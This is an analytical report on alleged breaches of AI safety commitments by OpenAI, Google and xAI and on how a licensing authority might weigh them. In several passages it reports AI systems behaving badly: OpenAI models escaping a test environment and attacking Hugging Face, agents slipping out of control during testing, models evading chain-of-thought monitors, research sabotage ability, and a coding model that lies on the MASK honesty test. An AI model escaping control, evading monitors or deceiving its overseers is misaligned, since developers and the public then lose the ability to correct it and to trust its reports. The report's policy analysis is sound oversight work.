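Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI devoted only 1–2% of its computing power to the problem. It quotes a researcher on the team as saying that most of this was "on the oldest cluster with the worst chips". Both claims come from an April 2026 article in The New Yorker by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz.

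The two percentages can't be compared directly, because OpenAI pledged a share of the computing power it had in July 2023, and its total grew afterwards. Suppose it had 100 units then and 500 a year later. The full pledge would be 20 units, or 4% of the new total. A team with 1–2% of that total would have 5 to 10 units, a quarter to a half of what OpenAI promised. The pledge also didn't fix how much the team would get in its first year. The team was probably short of computing power, but outsiders can't calculate by how much.

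Jan Leike, who had led the team, wrote when he left that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His statement fits the allegation but doesn't confirm the figures. OpenAI could argue that the four years run until July 2027 and that alignment work elsewhere in the company counts towards the total. It would then have to show its records of who used the computing power.

Florida's case may never decide whether OpenAI broke its 20% pledge. The state is suing mainly over harm to ChatGPT's users and misleading claims about the product. It uses the pledge as background, so it could win without any finding on it.

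The state also alleges that in 2024 OpenAI gave its model GPT-4o one week of safety evaluation when it needed months, in order to launch a day before a Google release. Members of the testing team later called the process "squeezed". However, a hurried evaluation breaks a safety framework only if the company skipped something the framework required. Florida cites a requirement for extensive outside evaluation of high-risk systems, but OpenAI had rated GPT-4o as medium risk.

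### GPT-5.3-Codex

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex is better documented. OpenAI released this model, which writes software, in February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI treated as having High capability in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had committed in that framework not to deploy a High-capability model until its risks were "sufficiently minimized".

The framework distinguishes safeguards against misuse, which stop outsiders from using a model to do harm, from safeguards against misalignment, which protect against the model itself. A misaligned model might deceive its developers, hide its abilities or sabotage their research. According to the Midas Project, the High rating obliged OpenAI to have misalignment safeguards in place, and OpenAI went ahead without them.

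OpenAI replied that the group had misread the rule (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The company said a model needs these safeguards only if it has both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently over long periods). It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy.

#### What OpenAI had in place

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, establishes most of the facts. OpenAI wrote in the introduction that it was "activating the associated safeguards". The safeguards it described in detail were against misuse: training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring conversations, acting against suspicious accounts and checking the identity of some users.

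OpenAI had much less in place for misalignment. It had been monitoring its staff's use of its Codex models for five months, but the monitoring was asynchronous, so it could not stop a harmful action as it happened. OpenAI conceded that this would not be adequate for a formal report on the safeguards for internal deployment. So if the framework required such safeguards, OpenAI almost certainly didn't have them, judging by its own report.

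#### What the rule meant

OpenAI added a note to the system card saying it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It accepted that a reader could think High cyber capability alone was enough to require the safeguards. It said it had meant them to be required when such capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, and promised to make this clearer in future versions.

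In the system card and the statements that Nolan reports, OpenAI gave no example of having explained the rule this way before the release. An internal draft or memo from 2025 that did so would help its case considerably.

The most useful independent reading of the framework is Zach Stein-Perlman's summary from April 2025, when OpenAI had just published it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* lists misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment, qualified with "probably", among the things that High cyber capability would trigger. This supports the Midas Project's reading, since Stein-Perlman was writing before the dispute and had no side to defend. The "probably" also gives OpenAI some support, because it shows that a careful reader found the text less than certain.

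Readers who read the wording after the release were firmer. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reached the same conclusion, according to Gallagher. All three have often criticised OpenAI, but none of them works for the Midas Project.

#### Whether the model was autonomous

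Even on its own reading, OpenAI needed to know whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. It admitted that it had no robust test for this and no settled threshold. It relied on substitute tests and the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group.

The evidence in the system card is mixed. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of 15 simulated attacks on computer networks, compared with 8 for its predecessor, and OpenAI wrote that the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model still making progress on difficult tasks after tens of hours. But the model solved none of the challenges in a separate set of multi-stage attack scenarios from the security company Irregular.

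Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found low rates of covert behaviour but a greater ability to sabotage AI research. It warned that this ability could weaken safety arguments that depend on a model being incapable of doing harm. But its tests were short, and Apollo told the model to carry out sabotage, so they provide little evidence about whether it would do so unprompted or escape detection.

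OpenAI could not rule out that the model had High cyber capability, so it assumed that it did. But it assumed that the model lacked long-range autonomy, even though it could not properly measure that either. If OpenAI had been equally cautious about both, its own reading of the framework would have required the misalignment safeguards.

The Midas Project also argues that OpenAI should have clarified an unclear rule before the release. The complaint is fair, because OpenAI published its clarification in the safety report for the model that the rule affected. On the public evidence, the group's reading of the framework is stronger than OpenAI's, though open to dispute.

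#### The legal position and later events

SB 53 had been in force for about five weeks when OpenAI released the model, so a breach of the framework might also have violated California law. OpenAI told Nolan that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". The California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

The question came up again in July, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during testing. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reported that some experts doubted OpenAI had properly implemented its misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment. The attack makes the February omission harder to dismiss as a technicality, because these safeguards are supposed to catch models acting against their developer's wishes. It involved other models,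 however, so it doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex did any harm.

### The missing risk tiers for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to meet its legal duties in California and its undertakings under the EU's code of practice. OpenAI (2026) said in its announcement that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks, but the company named the new document as its framework for SB 53, the California law. A later departure from the Preparedness Framework would therefore not automatically violate SB 53. The new document also contains no rule linking High cyber capability to misalignment safeguards, so a dispute like the one in February could not arise under it in the same form.

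The new framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down. OpenAI defines three tiers of increasing capability for each risk except manipulation.

The Midas Project alleges that OpenAI has since broken SB 53 at least three times (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The alleged violations involve the releases of a GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. Fortune found no tiers in any of the three safety reports. The maximum penalty for three violations would be $3 million.

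OpenAI again said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53. It pointed to the findings it publishes in its system cards and safety frameworks, and said the new framework explains how its existing practices fit particular legal requirements. For the three models, it had published assessments under the Preparedness Framework instead.

#### What the framework promises

Fortune described the framework as a commitment to assign every new model a tier in each of the four categories. The wording of OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is weaker than that:

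- OpenAI estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable".
- It calls the loss-of-control tiers "exploratory", except where they concern AI that improves itself.
- It has no worked-out tiers for manipulation, and thinks monitoring after release may deal with that risk better than testing beforehand.
- It never expressly promises to publish a tier for each model.

Other passages support the Midas Project's case. OpenAI promises to "review the risk tiers for each systemic risk category" when it decides whether the remaining risk from a model is acceptable. It also says it publishes details of its assessments when a model launches. SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of the risk assessments they carry out under their frameworks, along with the results.

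The gap matters less for cyberattacks and the use of biological and chemical weapons than for some other risks, because OpenAI left out the tier label but supplied most of the information. The second tiers for these risks are worded almost the same as the High thresholds in the Preparedness Framework, so a reader who knows that OpenAI rated a model High in one of these areas can work out that it reached at least tier 2. Similarly, OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity, which corresponds to tier 3.

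The Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework has no equivalent assessment for loss of control. This slightly overstates the gap, because OpenAI does assess self-improvement, which the new framework treats as part of this risk. But a reader can't work out the overall tier from the self-improvement assessment.

OpenAI published evidence directly relevant to Astra's tier for loss of control without saying which tier it thought the model had reached. A model at tier 2 roughly matches a human expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably avoid detection, including by monitors that read its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces while working. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that models of Astra's class could evade these monitors under adversarial conditions, mostly in tests that instructed them to do so. It also reports that Astra was less likely overall than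 an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to violate security and safety restrictions.

If OpenAI assigned a tier privately, it probably should have published the result in some form. If it didn't assign one, it would have to explain why an assessment was not "appropriate and practicable" for its most capable public model, less than two months after other OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment. The framework commits OpenAI to documenting why it considers a model's risks acceptable, so a regulator could ask for that document.

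Anyone can confirm that the published tiers are missing. Whether this is a breach is less clear than the headlines suggested. The case for a breach is strongest for loss of control.

### California's lawsuit

In late September, California subpoenaed OpenAI in a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). The investigation was not specifically about the Codex safeguards or the missing tiers. The state was also monitoring whether the wider industry was complying with its laws.

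California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control, and then "failed to comply with its own internal policies". According to the state, hundreds of AI agents took part in an attack lasting about two and a half days, and OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face contacted the company. The state also says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

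The head of the complaint names California's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, not SB 53. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reported that the state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the conduct. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit singles the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Pusateri added that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports on the incident and strengthened its safeguards.

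If California wins on its claim that OpenAI misled people, a licensing authority would have a court's finding that the company gave false assurances about safety. The authority could rely on this finding far more heavily than on a watchdog's analysis.

The two sides also disagree about whether OpenAI cooperated. California says the company "thwarted" its investigation by answering subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages. Pusateri says OpenAI has engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office. Cooperation could matter as much for a fitness test as the incident itself, since a licensing authority would depend on the company to answer its questions.

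### Google's late model card and the Deep Think update

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025 and published its model card, a short report on the model's abilities and safety, about three weeks later. Google had agreed in the 2023 White House commitments to publish reports on significant new models, including safety evaluation results. The commitments set no deadline. Google said that the March version was experimental and that it would publish the card when the model became generally available.

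In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the commitments it made in Seoul. The campaign group PauseAI organised the letter, so this accusation did not originate with the Midas Project. Google replied that it was meeting its public commitments.

Google's explanation is a plausible reading of the word "release", but it would allow a company to offer a model to a very large number of people and postpone the safety report by calling the model experimental. The people who used it in those three weeks faced whatever risks it posed, regardless of the label. Still, Google published the card, and a three-week delay is weak evidence that a company can't be trusted.

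The second case concerns Deep Think, a mode in which Google's Gemini models spend more computing power on hard problems. Google released an updated version on 12 February 2026. It scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning on visual puzzles, compared with 31.1% for the standard Gemini 3 Pro model.

In its Frontier Safety Framework, Google committed to running new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance", as Gallagher quotes it. The Midas Project asked whether Google had published any for this update. A Google spokesperson first said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the group asked again, Google added that it had run further safety evaluations and that they supported the launch.

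The following week Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the new Deep Think had already been running on this model, which would mean that people used an unannounced frontier model for seven days while Google cited tests of its predecessor. The timing makes this plausible but doesn't prove it.

Gallagher's comparison exaggerates the effect of the update, because one score comes from a mode that uses extra computing power and the other from a standard model. Measured against the 45.1% that Google reported for the earlier version of Deep Think in November 2025, the gain is still almost 40 percentage points, which is hard to describe as anything but material. Solving visual puzzles isn't dangerous, but the passage Gallagher quotes depends on a model's performance, whether or not the improvement looks dangerous.

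However, that passage commits Google to evaluating the model, not to publishing the results straight away. If Google ran the right evaluations before 12 February, it may have kept this commitment and only explained itself badly. If it ran only routine safety checks, or relied on tests of a different model, it probably broke the commitment. Google could clarify this by giving the evaluation dates and identifying the model it tested.

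### xAI's late framework and Grok Code Fast 1

Under the Seoul commitments, xAI had to publish a safety framework by February 2025. That month it published a draft that consisted largely of placeholders, according to Gallagher. xAI said it would produce a revised version within three months, but the fuller framework appeared only in August.

The Seoul text called for specific content, such as risk thresholds. xAI's draft had blanks in their place, so it didn't meet that description even if a draft counts as a publication. xAI also missed its own later deadline by about three months. This is close to an undisputed missed commitment, although delay alone shows less about a company's attitude to danger than releasing a model that its rules forbid.

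The August framework set an unusually clear limit by ruling out deployment of any xAI model that lied more than 50% of the time on the MASK test. MASK establishes what a model believes and then puts it under pressure to say something else. One week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model with a dishonesty rate of 71.9% on the test.

xAI's reply was that the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding. There is some sense in this. MASK measures whether a model makes false statements to people, and someone who uses a coding tool mainly wants working software. But coding tools also report on their own work. For instance, a dishonest one might tell a programmer that its code had passed every test when it had run none of them. Gallagher argues that the risk of losing control is, if anything, greater for models that carry out tasks by themselves.

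The timing counts against xAI more than that argument does. The framework was a week old, so xAI could hardly argue that it was out of date. Grok Code Fast 1 must have been nearly finished when xAI published the limit, so xAI could have exempted coding models in the text. Gallagher describes the limit as covering any model. If that is right, xAI either missed the commitment or read it in a way that its wording doesn't support.

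xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a rate of 49%. (Gallagher calls this an "honesty rate", but the description of it as just below the threshold shows that it means dishonesty.) That model complied, which is a point in xAI's favour, though it also shows how undemanding the limit was. xAI exceeded it in August 2025, before SB 53 took effect, so the release could not have violated that law.

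### Which cases an authority could decide on public evidence

The cases differ mainly in how much an authority could establish without the company's help:

| Case | Established by public evidence | Depends on interpretation | Known only to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 20% of computing power | OpenAI made the pledge and dissolved the team within a year | Whether other alignment work counts | How much computing power the team received |
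| OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI lacked adequate misalignment safeguards for internal use | Whether High cyber capability alone required them | What OpenAI meant by the rule in 2025, and how it judged the model's autonomy |
| OpenAI, risk tiers | OpenAI published no tiers for three releases | Whether the framework requires it to | Whether it assigned tiers privately |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro | The model card came about three weeks late | Whether an experimental version counts as a release | Little that matters |
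| Google, Deep Think | Performance rose sharply | Whether earlier evaluations could cover the update | Which model Google tested, and when |
| xAI, Seoul deadline | The full framework came six months late | Whether a draft was enough | Little that matters |
| xAI, Grok Code Fast 1 | The model scored 71.9% against a limit of 50% | Whether the limit covered coding models | Little that matters |

Grok Code Fast 1 is the strongest case, because the limit was numerical and the model clearly exceeded it. GPT-5.3-Codex is the second strongest, because most of the evidence comes from OpenAI's own report. In the Deep Think and computing-power cases, an authority could fairly ask the company for records, but it shouldn't treat the accusation as proved before seeing them.

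Companies have an incentive to resolve doubts in their own favour when only they hold the information. Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky saw this incentive under his company's old policy, though he doesn't think it led to unreasonable decisions. OpenAI had the same kind of incentive when it judged that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy.

These cases depend on the Midas Project to different degrees. Several people outside the group examined the wording in the Codex dispute, one of them before the dispute began, and Fortune's reporters checked the safety reports for the missing tiers. The accusations about Deep Think and Grok Code Fast 1 rest much more on the group's account of what Google and xAI promised and how they replied. An authority would need to read the versions of the companies' frameworks in force at the time, 12 February 2026 for Google and August 2025 for xAI, and ask both companies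 directly for their answers.

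## Studies that score companies on their commitments

Most of the disputed releases became public because a watchdog group or a journalist pursued them, so a company that nobody has examined closely may look better than one with persistent critics. A licensing authority might prefer a record that judges every company by the same criteria. Several groups have published scores that seem to do this, but the scores measure different things, and most are weaker evidence of breach than they appear.

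### Scoring the White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies that signed the 2023 White House commitments. The eight commitments include no threshold for compliance, so the researchers divided them into 30 yes-or-no indicators and wrote a criterion for each.

They looked for evidence in material each company had published by 31 December 2024, such as blog posts, technical reports and usage policies. They ignored leaks, press coverage and outside analysis, so that each company controlled its own score through what it disclosed. For indicators about an individual model, they assessed the company's flagship model.

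Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 (75.6%), and the whole team settled the rest. That isn't a high rate of agreement for yes-or-no questions, and the team blames much of the disagreement on ambiguous wording in the commitments. The researchers also published a reason for every score, and these reasons would be more useful to a licensing authority than the totals.

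The average score was about 52% (54% in the shorter version that Wang and colleagues published at a conference). OpenAI scored highest with 83%, and Apple, which signed a year after the first group, scored lowest with 13%. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 42.5%.

The companies did worst on the security of model weights, with an average of 17% and 11 zeros. Those figures count Palantir as a zero, but in the detailed scores the researchers gave it full marks because it doesn't develop frontier models. With full marks for Palantir, there are ten zeros and the average is 23%. Automatic passes also helped raise the average for watermarking to 92%, because a company whose flagship model produced no audio or images, such as Anthropic, got all four watermarking points.

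### How the researchers scored one indicator

One security indicator is based on a promise to limit model weight access to "those whose job function requires it". To pass, a company had to show that it gave access only to authorised staff who needed it, and that the restriction applied specifically to weights.

OpenAI passed because it had described AccessManager, an internal service that controls access to sensitive resources, including model weights. Anthropic failed because its Responsible Scaling Policy described tools for managing access but didn't specify that they restricted access to weights.

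Anthropic scored zero on this indicator because of what one document left out. The score does not show that any Anthropic employee could copy the weights. Anthropic had also said it was introducing two-party controls, which stop one person from acting alone, specifically to protect the weights, and the researchers gave it a point for that under a different indicator.

The researchers also seem to have applied this criterion unevenly. Google passed for limiting access to necessary personnel, and Microsoft passed for controlling access to its AI technology, but the researchers didn't mention weights in their published reasons for either pass. Cohere failed despite making a similar statement about its cloud infrastructure.

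This single point affects who comes first. OpenAI has 25 of the 30 points in the detailed scores and Anthropic has 24, so one more sentence in Anthropic's policy could have produced a tie. (The text of the paper already puts both companies at 83%.)

### What a zero means

Wang and colleagues gave a zero for weak evidence as well as for none. They acknowledge that a company might have kept a commitment without publishing proof. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish information about their conduct, so a company could have kept the other seven and still scored badly on them.

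Secrecy about security can also be prudent. A company that explains in detail how it detects theft by insiders helps insiders avoid detection. Companies could probably disclose more than they do, since at least one company satisfied each security indicator. But an authority couldn't reasonably treat a company as unfit for keeping such details private, and it could ask to see them in confidence.

The researchers sometimes scored companies on models that the commitments may not have covered. The July 2023 text covered only models more powerful than any then available, and the September version covered models more powerful than the company's own best. The researchers scored Microsoft on Phi-4, a small model that may not have met either description. They scored Meta on Llama 3.3, whose weights anyone can download, although the security commitment was about protecting proprietary and unreleased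 weights.

A pass can mislead too, because the researchers gave credit for constructive steps even when a company had also done something that suggested it wasn't keeping the commitment. Seven months after dissolving its Superalignment team, OpenAI got its point for advancing safety research because of its Preparedness Framework. Its pledge of computing power for that team wasn't a White House commitment, so OpenAI could have broken it completely without losing a point.

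The zeros for public reporting are better evidence because the companies had promised to report publicly. Under the commitment, reports should include the results of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. According to Wang and colleagues, Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta described such testing without giving the results. An authority would still have to check that the commitment covered the model and that the results weren't published elsewhere. If it confirmed both, it would have a fairly good case that the company missed the commitment.

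Even in this category, some criteria are stricter than the promise. Microsoft scored zero on reporting safety evaluations because it gave no results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. Companies had committed to report the evaluations they had conducted, so if Microsoft never ran those tests on Phi-4, it had no results to report.

### Who met the Seoul deadline

The Midas Project (2025) graded the 16 original Seoul signatories shortly after their deadline of 10 February 2025. It found that ten, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment. Six companies got an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-.

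If a signatory published no framework, that is much better evidence of breach than a score of zero for weight security. The company had promised to publish one by a known date, so failing to do so is itself a breach, and anyone can check it without access to the company's records.

The letter grades are less useful, because they combine whether a company met the commitment with how good the Midas Project thought its policy was. The group criticised vague risk thresholds at every company, including those that had published on time. Only six companies got an F, so at least four of the ten that fell short got a higher grade. Meta had published a framework by the deadline, so the finding against it must depend on the framework's contents. An authority could ignore the grades, but would need to know which part of the commitment each company had missed.

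### How much the frameworks promise

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined the promises themselves in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a study for SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management. The study covers 12 frameworks, the same number that METR lists in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

The researchers used 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies risks, how it analyses them, what it does about them and who makes the decisions. Anthropic scored highest (34%) and Cohere lowest (8%), with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 51%.

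These scores measure how much a company has committed to and how specifically, not its conduct, so Cohere could follow its framework fully and still score 8%.

A weak framework also makes a breach harder to prove. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions like pausing development, and concluded that this vague wording makes it difficult to tell whether companies have kept their commitments. No company scored as high as 25% for defining how much risk it would accept.

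An authority could use the study to decide how much weight to give a clean record. Suppose one company makes 50 specific promises and breaks five, while another makes ten and breaks one. Both have broken a tenth of their promises, but a simple count of breaches makes the first look five times worse. A third company that makes only vague promises may have no breaches counted against it, whatever it does.

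The study scores only companies that published a framework, so a Seoul signatory that published nothing is missing from the ranking, while one that published a poor framework is near the bottom.

### Grading overall practice

Seven experts graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), using evidence gathered up to 3 June. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI. The index has 37 indicators in six areas, and the experts chose how much weight to give each indicator within an area.

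Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. (OpenAI's grade is a C+ in the text of the index but a C in the table of grades.) Meta got a D+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

Much of the index covers matters other than broken promises, including results on safety benchmarks, military work, whistleblowing policies and whether a company completed the institute's own survey. A company can therefore lose marks for failing to do something it never promised.

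The reviewers did consider pledges to pause if models approached dangerous limits, and found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had "weakened or voided" theirs. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had created a lasting replacement.

However, a company can weaken a pledge without breaking it, and Anthropic announced its change. The Future of Life Institute groups that change with the other companies' changes in a single finding, which doesn't establish whether each company told the public or whether any of them broke its old pledge while it was in force.

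The index provides better evidence about companies with no framework. Four of the nine had not published one by June 2026. Two of them, Mistral and Z.ai, had signed the Seoul commitments (Z.ai under its old name, Zhipu) and were by then 16 months late. Either company might argue that its models weren't advanced enough for the commitments to apply, but otherwise this looks like a plain failure to do what they promised.

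The index's reviewers gave the four companies slightly higher marks for "signing" relevant safety commitments. If these included the Seoul text, Mistral and Z.ai gained from a commitment they hadn't kept.

The Future of Life Institute concedes that it can't verify companies' claims independently or assess how well they protect model weights. Its results also aren't fully independent of the other evidence. It used SaferAI's indicators and material to assess safety frameworks, so it means less that both organisations rank Anthropic first. One of the seven reviewers is the president of Encode, whose general counsel publicly rejected OpenAI's reading of its framework in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute.

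### How Anthropic ranks on each measure

| Study | What it measures | Anthropic's result | What a low score may mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Published evidence of keeping the White House commitments | 80%, second of 16 | The company did little, or published little |
| The Midas Project | Whether companies met the Seoul commitments, and how well | B-, the highest grade | The company published nothing, or published a weak policy |
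| Stelling and colleagues | How much a framework promises, and how specifically | 34%, first of 12 | The company promised little |
| Future of Life Institute | Safety practice as a whole | C+, first of 9 | Experts think poorly of the company's practice |

Anthropic ranks second on promises kept and first on both the quality of its promises and its overall practice. The difference in rank is small and comes down to one point out of 30, but the difference in marks is much larger. The 80% does not show that Anthropic kept most of its promises, nor does the 34% show that it broke most of them, though an official who saw only one of these figures might think so.

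Meta's results vary more. The company tied for fifth of 16 on the White House commitments, well above the average, but fell short on the Seoul commitments and got a D+ for overall practice.

None of these results isolates critics' strongest objection to Anthropic, that in February 2026 it dropped its promise to pause. The White House, Seoul and SaferAI scores all predate that change. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticised it severely but still ranked Anthropic first, because they were also grading many other things. A study that measured only whether companies still stood by their original pledges might well have ranked Anthropic lower.

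The useful evidence of breach in these studies is in a few individual findings, mainly the frameworks that Seoul signatories never published and the test results missing from reports that companies had promised to the White House. No company's total score is evidence of breach. An authority could start with those findings and ask each company to produce the document or explain why the commitment didn't apply. It shouldn't count a zero for weight security against a company unless it has asked to see the security arrangements and found them inadequate.

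## Whether past breaches predict future conduct

Once an authority has confirmed that a developer broke a commitment, it still has to decide how much the breach matters for a licence. A fitness test predicts how the developer will behave, so a breach is evidence of unfitness only if unfit developers commit such breaches more often than fit ones do.

### Weighing a breach with a likelihood ratio

Statisticians measure the strength of this kind of evidence with a likelihood ratio. This is the probability of seeing the evidence if the company is unfit, divided by the probability of seeing it if the company is fit. Here "unfit" means that the company would not reliably carry out the safeguards its licence required. To update its view, the authority multiplies the odds of unfitness by the ratio:

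odds after the breach = odds before the breach × (probability of a breach if unfit ÷ probability of a breach if fit)

The following numbers are invented. Suppose 20 out of 100 companies are unfit, so the odds that a company is unfit are 1 to 4. Over a few years, 60% of the unfit companies and 30% of the fit ones commit a material breach, meaning one serious enough to matter to safety or to the authority's decision. Unfit companies are twice as likely to commit a material breach (a likelihood ratio of 2), so one such breach raises the odds to 1 to 2, a 33% probability that the company is unfit.

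Counting companies gives the same result. Twelve of the 20 unfit companies commit a breach, as do 24 of the 80 fit ones. Of the 36 companies with a breach, then, 12 are unfit. An authority that refused all 36 would turn away two fit companies for every unfit one, and it would still license the eight unfit companies that had no breach.

Now suppose competition is so intense that 90% of unfit companies and 80% of fit ones commit a material breach. One breach then raises the probability of unfitness only from 20% to 22%. But if 30% of unfit companies and only 3% of fit ones conceal a breach, and the authority finds that a company has done so, the probability rises from 20% to 71%.

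| Invented example | Unfit companies that do it | Fit companies that do it | Likelihood ratio | Probability of unfitness if the company did it | Probability if it did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material breach | 60% | 30% | 2 | 33% | 13% |
| Material breach under intense competition | 90% | 80% | 1.1 | 22% | 11% |
| Concealing a breach | 30% | 3% | 10 | 71% | 15% |

Concealment is the rarest behaviour in the table, even among unfit companies, but it is by far the strongest evidence of unfitness because fit companies hardly ever do it. So for each breach, an authority should ask how often a well-run company would have done the same. Lying to a regulator about whether a safeguard is working is much stronger evidence than publishing a report three weeks late, which many well-run companies do.

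In the second row, where nearly every developer breaks its commitments, a kept promise is stronger evidence than a broken one. A clean record lowers the probability of unfitness from 20% to 11%, while a breach barely changes it. The authority therefore has reason to trust a developer that keeps a demanding promise while its rivals drop theirs.

The 71% figure assumes that the authority recognises concealment correctly. If it mistook an innocent omission for concealment in 5% of the companies that concealed nothing, it would find concealment in about 34% of unfit companies and 8% of fit ones. A finding would then raise the probability of unfitness to only 52%. This is a serious problem for quiet removals, since an employee may have forgotten to list a change. The 71% figure also depends on the assumed share of companies that are unfit. If that share were only 5%, even a correct finding of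 concealment would raise the probability of unfitness to only 34%.

Several breaches are stronger evidence than one, but only if they are independent. With the rates in the first row, a second independent breach raises the probability from 33% to 50%, and a third raises it to 67%. If three releases lack the same disclosure because of how the company interpreted one sentence, as may have happened with OpenAI's missing risk tiers, they are closer to a single breach.

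Nobody has measured these rates for AI developers, but studies of repeat misconduct in other industries give some idea of how well a company's record can predict its future conduct.

### Repeat misconduct by financial advisers

Some of the clearest evidence concerns people rather than companies. In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, Egan, Matvos and Seru (2016) compiled records from 2005 to 2015 for about 1.2 million US financial advisers. Advisers must disclose complaints, regulatory actions and criminal cases to FINRA, the body that oversees brokers. The researchers counted only six of FINRA's 23 types of disclosure as misconduct, including customer disputes that ended in a settlement or an award, and final regulatory or criminal decisions.

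In an average year, 0.60% of advisers had a new misconduct disclosure. Among advisers who had one, the rate was 11% in the year after that disclosure, about 4% in the fifth year and 1.5% in the ninth. Related complaints that spill over from one year to the next could inflate the early figures, but they are a much less plausible explanation for the ninth-year rate, which was still two and a half times the average.

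About 27% of advisers with a misconduct record had at least two offences. If misconduct were random, the figure would be about 2%. Bad workplaces don't explain the pattern either. Among advisers at the same firm, in the same county and in the same year, past offenders were still about five times as likely to offend as the average adviser.

So a record can be a good predictor even though the risk of a new offence remains small. Even at five times the usual rate, the risk is about 3% a year, so nearly all advisers with a record commit no new offence in a given year. The risk also declines as the record ages, so a licensing authority that treated a nine-year-old breach like one from last year would be ignoring most of what this study found.

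Egan and colleagues contrast advisers with doctors, roughly 1% of whom face a malpractice case each year, similar to the rate of misconduct among advisers. But more than half of all doctors eventually face a case, whereas misconduct is concentrated in around 8% of advisers. A malpractice case therefore does little to distinguish a bad doctor from a good one. Missed safety commitments could follow either pattern, but critics have accused most leading developers of some breach, which suggests that minor breaches, at least, are more like malpractice.

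The researchers left pending disputes out of their measure because nobody had yet decided who was at fault. But they noticed that advisers with a pending dispute were more likely to have engaged in misconduct than advisers with no disputes. Unproven allegations can therefore be some evidence of misconduct, which is relevant to AI developers because almost everything in their records is still an allegation.

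### Companies that break rules repeatedly

Research on companies is more mixed. *Longitudinal patterns of regulatory violations in chemical corporations* (Kluin, Blokland and colleagues, 2025) uses data from 5,975 safety inspections of 567 Dutch companies that handle dangerous chemicals. Inspectors found 11,079 violations between 2007 and 2021, and 93.8% of the companies had at least one.

In an industry like that, a single violation is almost no evidence that a company is unfit. Assume again that 20% of companies are unfit, and that every one of them has had a violation. Learning that a company had violated a rule at least once would then raise the probability that it was unfit from 20% to just over 21%. The increase would be even smaller if some unfit companies had no violations.

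Long records of violations are more useful. About 11% of the companies had more than 40 violations each, and together they accounted for a third of the total. This concentration partly reflects how often inspectors visited, since one company had 47 inspections and others had only one. But Kluin and colleagues don't think the extra inspections fully explain it.

Earlier studies differ greatly in how common they found corporate offending to be. Edwin Sutherland examined the 70 largest non-financial corporations in the United States over about 45 years and found that 68 were repeat offenders. Simpson, Layana and Galvin followed 3,385 large companies between 1996 and 2013 and found that only 15.4% broke the rules even once. The length of the studies and the kinds of offence they counted probably explain much of the difference.

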